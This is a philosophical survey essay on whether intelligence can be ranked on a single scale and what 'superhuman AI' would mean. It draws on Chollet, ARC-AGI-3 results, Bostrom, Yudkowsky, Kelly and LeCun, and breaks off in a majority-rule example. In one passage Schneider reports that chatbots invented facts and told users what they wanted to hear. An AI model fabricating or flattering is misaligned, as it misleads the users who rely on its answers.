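# Can intelligence be ranked on one scale, and what would count as superhuman AI?

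## What it would mean to rank intelligence

Most people would readily say that a human is more intelligent than a squirrel. People also rank pupils against each other, dogs against cats, and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI) systems against their users. Companies and governments now speak of AI that is "smarter than humans". The phrase suggests a single scale of intelligence, with squirrels near the bottom, people well above them, and room above people for machines. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a scale exists.

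Researchers do not share a definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) notes that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define it for a 1986 study, they all gave somewhat different answers. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions into one, roughly the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. This is an adequate starting point because it covers people, animals and programs, all of which researchers call "agents".

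Even on that definition, comparing a human with a squirrel is harder than it looks. Squirrels bury nuts in autumn and dig them up months later, and the writer Kevin Kelly uses this feat of memory to argue against ranking intelligence on a single scale. Someone who still answers "the human, obviously" could be claiming only that some pairs of agents can be ranked, including this one. They could also be claiming that every pair can be ranked, including a surgeon and a chatbot. A further claim concerns distances, for instance that a human is further above a squirrel than a squirrel is above a snail. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one may not support the others. For example, the human could rank above the squirrel even if nobody could sensibly rank the surgeon and the chatbot.

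### Order and distance

In a complete ranking, any two agents are either tied or one ranks above the other, as when people are ranked by height. A partial ranking orders some pairs but not others. Ordering a family by descent, for example, puts a grandmother before her grandson but puts neither of two cousins before the other. A single scale gives every agent one level of intelligence, so it produces a complete ranking.

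The least controversial way to rank two agents is by dominance. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If each agent does better on some tasks, dominance can't rank them, so someone has to choose how much weight each task gets in an overall score, as a school does when it counts the final exam twice. The scores in this table are invented and run from 0 to 10.

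| Agent | Planning | Finding buried food | Average, equal weights | Average, food counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Squirrel | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Mouse | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squirrel dominates the mouse, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. The human and the squirrel win one task each, so their order depends on the weights. The human ranks higher if finding food counts for less than about 64% of the total, and the squirrel ranks higher if it counts for more. The scores can't determine the right weight, which has to come from a purpose or from a theory of what intelligence is. The squirrel's lead over the mouse also depends on which tasks are included. If the list had one more task, at which the mouse did better, the squirrel would no longer dominate it.

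An aggregation rule turns results on many tasks into one overall comparison, and the simplest such rule is averaging. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) sketch a more careful rule, which they go on to reject. It sorts cognition into types of task, weights them, scores the system on each, and combines the scores with a function that lowers the total when a system fails badly at something important. A brilliant chess program that can do nothing else would then score low, which is probably what most people want. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that some rival rule, about as plausible, will always give a very different result.

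Distances ask for more than order. An ordinal scale gives order alone: from the finishing positions in a race, nobody can tell whether the winner was ahead by a metre or by a lap. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. (Even so, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. "Twice as intelligent" would need a scale with a real zero.)

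Relabeling the levels shows how ranking agents differs from measuring the gaps between them. If three agents are at levels 1, 2 and 3, squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 9. The order is the same, but the two gaps were equal before and now the upper one is two thirds larger than the lower. If intelligence has only an order, both sets of labels are equally good, and there is no fact about which gap is bigger.

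Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially requires a linear ordering of intelligence on the vertical axis, but an ordering is not enough. With order alone, a forecaster can draw the same history of steady improvement as a straight line, an exponential or a curve that flattens out, just by relabelling the axis. Anyone who cares about the shape of the curve needs either an interval scale of intelligence or a quantity that already has units, such as the hours of work a system can finish.

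### Skill, learning and generality

Chollet, an AI researcher who wrote his paper while at Google, thinks that skill at a task, the most obvious thing to score, stops being a good measure of intelligence once machines are included in the comparison. Chess is one of his main examples. In a person, mastery of chess is good evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing the game and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was useful beyond similar board games.

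Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a machine by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it so much practice that it meets hardly anything new. His extreme example of the second method is a lookup table that matches each situation to the most similar one on file. With unlimited data, the table would play any video game well but have almost no ability to handle unfamiliar situations. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

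Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks neither could have prepared for, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. A ranking by skill can easily be the reverse of a ranking by learning efficiency. A chess engine will beat a child who learned the rules last week, but the child can learn draughts in an afternoon, while the engine can play only chess.

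Breadth is a separate matter. A narrow system does well at a limited set of tasks, while a general one does well across many. Chollet grades breadth by how much novelty a system can handle. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs shows what he calls local generalization. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes broad generalization. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new kinds of tasks, which in 2019 he saw only in humans and possibly some other animals.

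Human intelligence is general only within limits, which Chollet explains by comparing it to physical fitness. If researchers tested a crowd of people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would probably correlate, and it would be reasonable to speak of general fitness. But the fittest person alive would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people come close to the best answer when asked for the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Chollet concludes that intelligence only makes sense relative to a chosen range of tasks. He rejects attempts to measure everything on "a single absolute scale", and would measure machines against humans on tasks that matter to humans.

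Measuring learning instead of skill still requires weights, because learning uses several resources and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, faced this problem when it turned his definition into a test. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation lists data, time, computing and risk among the resources a player might use, then makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to reduce them all to one number, the count of moves. Thinking between moves is not counted. That choice is defensible, but a test that counted computing could well rank the same players differently.

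In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1% on these games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model had scored 99.9% by September in a run that cost about $19,000, and at its highest effort setting it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Those results came from a setup that preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%.

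OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly on the puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the shortfall to the test setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a perfect score for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, again only with a special setup. It is not obvious which of a model's scores should count as its level of intelligence, or whether to rank the model alone or together with its memory.

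The human baseline also involves a choice. For each level, it is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 9 of 13 players completed one game and only 2 of 12 completed another. "Human level" on this test therefore means the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical person. Every claim that an AI is above human level depends on whom the AI is compared with, which could as easily be the best expert, a team, or all of humanity.

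### Where the one-line picture comes from

The idea of a machine more intelligent than any human goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

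Good's definition does not need a single scale, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity ranks above them all however the activities are weighted. Good also did not think of people and computers as higher and lower versions of one thing, since he credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, superintelligence. The word appears in the title of his *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is a relaxed form of dominance. "Virtually all" allows the machine to fall short in a few domains, and "of interest" excludes tasks nobody cares about, although somebody has to decide which those are. In a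 2009 answer for Edge, Bostrom explained that by intelligence he meant a "panoply of cognitive capacities", including creativity, social intuition and wisdom.

The stages before superintelligence require a single scale. In Bostrom's book, AI starts far below a human baseline, reaches rough parity with it, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and finally goes far beyond that. A system that is better than people at some things and worse at others must fall somewhere along that route, but dominance cannot determine where, because neither the system nor people are better at everything.

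Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model. In its usual form, narrow AI is at the bottom, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at about the human level, and superintelligence is at the top. They note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes narrow AI as doing its particular job "at human levels or better", yet it ranks below humans because it can do so little else. The ranking therefore depends on breadth as well as performance, but nobody has stated how to weigh one against the other. The model remains popular, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) adds a fourth level above superintelligence, called ultraintelligence.

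The best-known drawing of the line is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it in lectures and described it in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that everyday life suggests a scale with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own version puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, with the last two almost touching, and leaves a long stretch to the right for minds that do not exist yet. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

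Both men put the four figures in the same order but disagreed about the distances between them, and forecasts depend on those distances. If the village idiot and Einstein are nearly the same point, a machine that reaches the first may pass the second very soon afterwards. Yudkowsky's evidence was that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, among them a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A mouse has those too, so a list of parts cannot be what separates it from Einstein. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates the case with other measures, including the number of neurons, the amount of evolutionary work behind each difference, and performance on various tasks. Neurons and evolutionary work do have units, but someone still has to show that intelligence rises in step with the number of neurons. Using performance on various tasks again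 requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hofstadter makes sense only if people, animals and machines can be ranked on a single scale, so the first question is whether they can. If they can't, we still need to decide what calling an AI superhuman would mean. Good's answer, that it is better than everyone at everything, is clear but sets an extremely high bar. One alternative is to count only the tasks that give an agent influence over the world.

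## Arguments for and against a single scale

Critics of the single scale start from something nobody disputes, that thinking involves many abilities. Some of them end with a much stronger claim, that "smarter than humans" means nothing. The argument is easier to assess with its steps laid out:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, such as remembering places, doing arithmetic and reading faces.
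2. Agents have these abilities in different mixes, so each of two agents is often ahead of the other at something.
3. Nothing determines how much each ability should count.
4. So no single scale of intelligence is the correct one.
5. So it is meaningless to call a machine smarter than a human.

Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the first two steps. People disagree about whether anything determines the weights and, if nothing does, whether the conclusion about machines follows.

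*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) sorts AI researchers into two camps. Realists think there is one universal capacity that every intelligent system has to some degree, so it makes sense to rank systems by it. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, and the strictest pluralists think it is confused to rank an octopus against a chatbot at all. These views are the ends of a spectrum, and someone in the middle might say that one system is more intelligent than another at a given task without ranking them overall.

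### Kelly's animals and the supersized machines

Kevin Kelly argues against a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He complains that technical people draw intelligence as if it were loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. If they were right, he argues, we could rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale from least to most intelligent. He says there is no scientific evidence of such an order, and that zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking but have no single measure of overall intelligence.

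Most people who try the exercise would probably put the gorilla ahead of the horse and then get stuck on the octopus. This suggests that we don't know a complete ranking, but it doesn't show that none exists. The stars had definite distances even though nobody measured the distance to one beyond the sun until 1838. To rule out a single ranking, Kelly needs to show that animals rank differently on different abilities, which is why he brings in the squirrel. He argues that a squirrel's mind combines one excellent ability, its memory, with several weak ones, and this point doesn't depend on the exact details of its memory. He thinks the same is true of machines, since a calculator is excellent at arithmetic and useless at everything else.

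Kelly also compares the scale of intelligence to the old "ladder" of evolution, with humans on the top rung. Every species alive today has some three billion years of reproduction behind it, so in his view a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. This is a fair point about evolution, but it doesn't carry over to intelligence, because species that are equally evolved in Kelly's sense can still differ in a particular ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed.

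He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. An April Fools' paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), applies the same reasoning to size, giving seven mock arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or even "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". The argument adds that there are infinitely many such measures, and that any machine will be larger than a person on some and smaller on others. According to a footnote, lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". Cargo ships are obviously larger than people, so the argument must be flawed, and readers are meant to suspect the same of the argument about intelligence.

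The joke undermines the claim that such comparisons are meaningless. Size can be measured in many ways, but two things can still be compared when the measures agree. A cargo ship, for example, is longer, taller, heavier and bulkier than a person. When the measures disagree, as with a four-metre fishing rod that is longer than any person but much lighter, it isn't clear that "Which is larger?" has an answer. Size therefore has only a partial ranking, and people manage well with it.

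But the joke also works only if abilities correlate about as closely as measures of size do. If two objects have the same shape and material, the taller one must also be heavier, because doubling the height multiplies the weight by eight. The fishing rod is an exception only because of its odd shape. No law of geometry connects remembering acorns with playing chess. Whether those two abilities are correlated is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for people, animals and machines.

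If ten abilities varied independently, so that being good at one gave no hint about the others, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents was ahead on all ten would be 1 in 512. In nearly every pair, each agent would be better than the other at something, so we could almost never use dominance to tell which was smarter.

Even then, some pairs of minds could be ranked. Kelly's essay lists minds that might be superior to ours in some way, starting with one like a human's that answers faster. A faster copy of a person would do at least as well as the original at everything, and better at anything with a deadline. The copy would therefore dominate the original, and no choice of weights could reverse their order. Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He may be right, but the prediction makes sense only if we understand what it would mean for a machine to do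 everything better than us.

### Choosing the weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument, which challenges the weights. They first object to the phrase "human-level" on three grounds. Its meaning shifts, since people treated chess as a peak of human intellect until machines mastered it. It is vague, because nobody has said how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. It is also hard to justify as a standard, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and nobody measures against them.

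They object that any scoring rule (Model X) has a rival (Model Y) that is about as plausible but gives a very different result. They do not prove this, but they support it by pointing to the enormous number of possible goals and environments. Humans would fail almost immediately in interstellar space or the deep sea, and they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A list of tasks that humans do well on therefore leaves out most of what an agent could face.

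Even with familiar abilities, it is hard to decide which ones a single scale should include. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is not obvious that it belongs in the same score as verbal puzzles. Yet leaving it out would exclude a large part of what human brains do.

One answer is to include every task in the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, bases its picture of AI progress on a measure that two of its authors, Legg and Hutter, proposed in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average performance across every task that a computer program could define, with simpler tasks counting for more. Every agent gets a number, which creates what the report calls "a continuum of intelligence", with a theoretical best agent at the end.

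Anyone can write down a single scale, and Legg and Hutter have written down a principled one, so a critic can object only that it is one of many. Its weights come from a decision to favour tasks with short descriptions, and a person who cares about medicine or farming has no obvious reason to share that preference. Genewein and colleagues concede that they do not use the score literally, that someone who finds its range of tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of human interest, and that real systems may be "jagged" relative to humans. They define superintelligence without a score, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks. This is Bostrom's relaxed form of dominance with a stronger human comparison group.

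A second answer is that no set of weights is correct, but that this doesn't matter much. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agrees that intelligence is "highly multi-dimensional" but sees no problem in calling one thing more intelligent than another. He compares it to the quality of a house, which is also multi-dimensional, though a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can replace it in his argument with a list of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering.

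Houses are easier to rank than minds because they have an agreed purpose, which minds lack. Carlsmith asks which house is better to live in, and that rules out many silly weightings. For that purpose, the shack might win on heating bills and cleaning, and the mansion on nearly everything else. Two buyers could score the mansion at 70 and 95 out of 100 and both still prefer it. The argument about Model X and Model Y therefore has a gap, because two models can give very different scores and still put the agents in the same order. To show that two agents have no ranking, a critic needs two plausible models that put them in opposite orders.

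Sometimes that is easy. Someone who hates commuting will choose a small flat next to the office over the mansion. It is harder when comparing the human and the squirrel. With the invented scores given earlier, the squirrel ranks higher only if finding buried food counts for more than about 64% of intelligence, and anyone who ranks it higher would have to defend a weight that high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare two siblings in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that there is no obvious way to say who is smarter if one is better at composing music and the other at writing novels. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they say it seems "a little silly" to insist that the two are equally smart.

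Suppose the siblings differ by the same margin on every skill, and one is better only at music. That sibling has the higher total score only if music has more weight than the other two thousand skills combined.

One possible answer, from Chilson and Schwitzgebel, is that skills do not come in natural units. Someone could split music into two thousand entries, such as fugues, waltzes and film scores. This is a good objection to counting skills, but it is weaker when the skills are clearly different. If the other sibling also repairs engines, negotiates contracts and learns languages quickly, nobody could plausibly claim that those are all one skill. The objection is strongest for lists of similar tasks, and many AI benchmarks are lists of this kind.

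### Do abilities come in bundles?

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander says he thinks ordinary concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, grip strength and any number of other things. One word can cover all these claims because they will probably all turn out true together. If Tyson is compared with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, one might box better and the other lift more, and Alexander thinks it would be a mistake to insist that either is objectively stronger. He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he is smarter than Beethoven.

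Alexander also says what would prove him wrong. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither were related to winning fights, "strength" would be a worthless concept that people should abandon. The parody needs this test but does not include it. He thinks human mental abilities pass the test, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

A single scale is harder to defend when the comparison includes machines. By Alexander's own account, arm strength and leg strength go together in people because they have common causes, such as age, health, hormones and exercise. None of these causes apply to a forklift, which can lift far more than Tyson but can't box. "Stronger" is therefore useful for comparing one person with another, and perhaps one forklift with another, but much less useful for comparing Tyson with a forklift. Chilson and Schwitzgebel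 similarly argue that IQ tests at best correlate with a wider set of abilities in one species.

Alexander argues that AI models are unlike forklifts because brains and modern AI are both large networks that learn, and a bigger network with a better design and more training data tends to improve at a very wide range of tasks at once. On this account, size and data do for AI models roughly what health and exercise do for muscles. This is a good reason to expect a model to be better than an earlier one at most things, but a weaker reason to expect it to be better than a person at most things, because models and people learn from different material and have different hardware. Alexander expects AI to be smarter than humans in enough ways that the comparison with humans and chimpanzees will feel appropriate. He doesn't expect it to be smarter in every way, since he doesn't think humans are smarter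 than chimpanzees in every way either.

Forecasters who give up the single scale still have to assume that abilities rise together. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value" and even writes differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought Bostrom's argument depended on it, because the claim that AI would move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence is much weaker without it. Davis noted that processing speed, memory and brain size have units, but that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across animals because nobody has a useful measure of animal intelligence.

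Davis also questioned whether more intelligence always brings more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but no animal gained control of the planet. Bostrom expected the gap between a superintelligence and us to be like the gap between us and mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It pointed out that Bostrom had called his equations "intended for illustration only" and had said that one could replace the single number with a many-dimensional profile of abilities. Bostrom also wrote that if we somehow knew that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do, because it might be a collection of special-purpose methods for solving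 test questions.

MIRI preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not mention intelligence. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems may be able to build still better programmers, and other reasoning abilities should improve along with programming. This version does not require a single scale, but it does depend on those other abilities improving too. MIRI listed whether they would among the most important questions, since abilities such as strategy or social manipulation might lag far behind programming.

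MIRI had the stronger argument about speed. Davis had said that running a machine faster only saves time, because a slower one could eventually do the same work. MIRI replied that a scientist thinking a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI acknowledged that some of this advantage would disappear if the work involved slow experiments. But a much faster mind would have an advantage over an otherwise similar one on almost every task, and the difference in speed can be measured.

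Yudkowsky and Soares have since accepted the core of Davis's objection. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on their book's website, they answer "No" and cite his review as an example of the criticism. They add that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but that humans still far outclass chimpanzees.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, attacked the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. The technology site The Decoder reported the dispute that followed in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. One of his examples was chess, which people don't have the memory to play well because it requires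 searching a huge tree of possible moves.

LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that evolution made humans good at surviving in the physical world, and that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen, for example, as the greatest chess player of all time, but programmers can easily write software that plays much better, so he is good at chess only by human standards.

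Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. He called a system general if its design lets it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He was impressed that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because with limited time, memory and attention they can handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems.

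Neither standard helps much with ranking. Hassabis's is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop running a suitable learning program could also learn anything computable, so by his standard it would be as general as Einstein. Kelly similarly argues that different kinds of computer are equivalent only if we ignore limits on time and memory, which real thinkers can't do.

LeCun's standard is too hard to meet. The vast majority of possible problems, such as reproducing one particular table of a billion random digits, have no pattern and interest no one. A machine could fail at all of these and still be better than people at everything people care about.

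LeCun has a stronger case when he denies that humans are the natural standard of generality. Humans and machines can still be compared, though, and his own chess example ranks the program above Carlsen. His paper also keeps the word "superhuman". It proposes that AI researchers aim for systems that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It would measure such systems by how fast they learn. This standard is close to dominance, but it compares speed of learning instead of skill. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and the paper doesn't settle how to decide which non-human tasks are useful.

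Kelly and LeCun also argue from trade-offs. Kelly says that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues would give protein folding and laundry folding to two different AI systems. This is probably right when two systems have the same resources. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, as Carlsmith notes, while a computer can fill a warehouse. A generalist machine with far more resources than a brain could lose to the best protein program and the best laundry robot and still be better than any human at both jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system may match specialists if it sends each task to a dedicated part of itself.

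### Very capable systems with serious weaknesses

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others "savant systems". She groups them with superintelligent systems under the heading "hyperintelligence". Her main example was chatbots, which could write a ten-page paper in seconds but also invented facts and told users what they wanted to hear. She contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour matches a normal human's across cognitive tasks. To meet that definition, developers would have to make chatbots worse at many things, and they have no reason to. So Schneider thinks that AI could become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and that people who wait for such a stage could miss what is happening.

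An uneven profile is compatible with a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare AI progress to climbing a mountain, where every climber passes the three-quarter mark on the way to the summit, but not by the same path. A system with an uneven profile could likewise pass the human level overall without resembling a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider that the paths can differ, but they deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

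Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to describe intelligence as "familiar" or "strange", depending on how closely a system thinks and behaves like us. Dogs are fairly familiar, octopuses less so, and AI is the strangest yet. An image-recognition program may sort photographs very well and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People find this ridiculous, but a different kind of mind might find it just as ridiculous that optical illusions fool people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one silly error is poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence, and that one excellent score, on an IQ test for example, is poor evidence of broad abilities.

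Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think we should take strange intelligence more seriously while being less sure what it implies about how to treat the systems that have it. Some people think intelligence or the capacity to reason gives a being moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. If so, an AI nothing like a human could still be highly intelligent in its own way, and that could matter morally. Others think intelligence matters only as a sign of something else, such as sentience or membership of a moral community. In that case an unfamiliar mind is harder to judge, because the usual link between intelligence and those properties might be missing.

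Relying on particular failures to argue that AI abilities are uneven is risky. A 2025 forum post, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, described asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, although the model could program and write in dozens of languages. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 had managed the same task. Another agreed that current abilities were uneven, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If that happened, a single line would be a reasonable sketch of the overall change, but it still would not show where to place a system partway through, which is the kind of system people argue about.

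*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* (2025), a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the supersized machines example against the critics. It defines AGI as the point when nobody can find any way in which AI is less capable than humans, and compares the difficulty of dating that point to that of naming the day a baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that however skilled AI systems become, they will still do some things that look incredibly dumb to us and are bad for the systems themselves. If he is right, AGI as the post defines it may never arrive.

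The post concedes that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but argues that this stopped mattering once humans could reshape the world. A weakness does matter much less if a system can work around it. Easwaran observes that people turn on the light before entering a dark room and avoid problems they are bad at, and expects AI systems to learn similar habits. For example, a language model that makes mistakes when predicting a program's output can run the program instead.

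But Easwaran thinks that a system attempting something really big will run into things it is very bad at and can't avoid. An opponent can also look for these weaknesses, as players well below champion level did with OpenAI Five. Easwaran thinks the danger from AI remains, but he expects it to look weirder than in most accounts, where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

### Ranking some pairs

The strictest pluralists would reject even the easy comparisons. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this position with desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. In a forest this method would fail, and landmarks would work better. A realist says that ants and humans both solve the problem of finding a path, some better than others. A strict pluralist replies that this problem exists only in the mind of the human observer,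 and that the ant and the human are doing different things.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with that position. If every way of thinking that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how efficient a system is or how dangerous it is to others. Strict pluralism is also less convincing for AI than for ants, because AI can be compared with people on the same task. Carlsen and a chess program play the same game, and a client can ask a lawyer and a chatbot for the same contract and compare the results.

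Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not go that far. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Yet measuring narrowness raises the same problem as measuring intelligence, because there is no agreed way to count and weight the things a system can do. If almost all plausible measures of narrowness still rank a chess program as narrower than a human, almost all plausible measures of intelligence could also rank some pairs in the same order.

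The critics therefore have a good case against a single correct ranking of all agents. Einstein and Beethoven are enough to cast doubt on one, because a sensible person could give more weight to either physics or music. But the critics have not shown that no pair can be ranked, so the lack of a single correct scale doesn't make "smarter than humans" meaningless. One agent can reasonably be ranked above another if it comes out ahead under every set of weights that someone could seriously defend. By this test, Einstein is smarter than the toddler, and a much faster copy of a person is smarter than that person. "Seriously defend" is vague, so some cases will be borderline, and a current AI system compared with a skilled professional may well be one of them. How many such cases there are depends on how often agents that are better at some things are worse at others, which is an empirical question.

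## What mathematics says about combining abilities into one score

A ranking is fairly secure if only extreme weights would reverse it, and anyone with the scores can calculate how extreme they would have to be. The scores in this table are invented, like the earlier ones, but they run from 0 to 100 and cover four tasks.

| Agent | Recalling food caches | Planning | Tool-making | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
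| Person | 20 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Squirrel | 90 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the person averages 75 and the squirrel about 29. Suppose cache recall gets a share *w* of the total weight and the other three tasks split the rest equally. The squirrel is 70 points ahead on cache recall and an average of 85 points behind on the others. It therefore ranks first only if 70*w* > 85(1 − *w*), so cache recall has to count for more than 85/155, or about 55%, of the total weight.

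Splitting the remaining weight unequally makes little difference. If planning gets all of it, the squirrel ranks first only when cache recall has more than 50% of the total weight. If language gets all of it, the threshold is about 58%. So anyone who ranks the squirrel first by a weighted average has to believe that cache recall makes up more than half of intelligence.

The calculation assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. Suppose a researcher re-marks the cache test out of 1,000, so that the squirrel gets 900 and the person 200. Their abilities haven't changed, but with equal weights the squirrel now averages 231 and the person 120. Even if every test is put back on a scale of 0 to 100, the cache scores still depend on what somebody decided counts as full marks. A rule that uses only the order of the agents on each task would be safer.

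### Letting the tasks vote

Majority rule ranks one agent above another if it wins on more tasks, so nobody has to compare points across tasks. The person beats the squirrel by three tasks to one, however the researcher scores the cache test. But with three agents, majority rule can fail to produce a ranking.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
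| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

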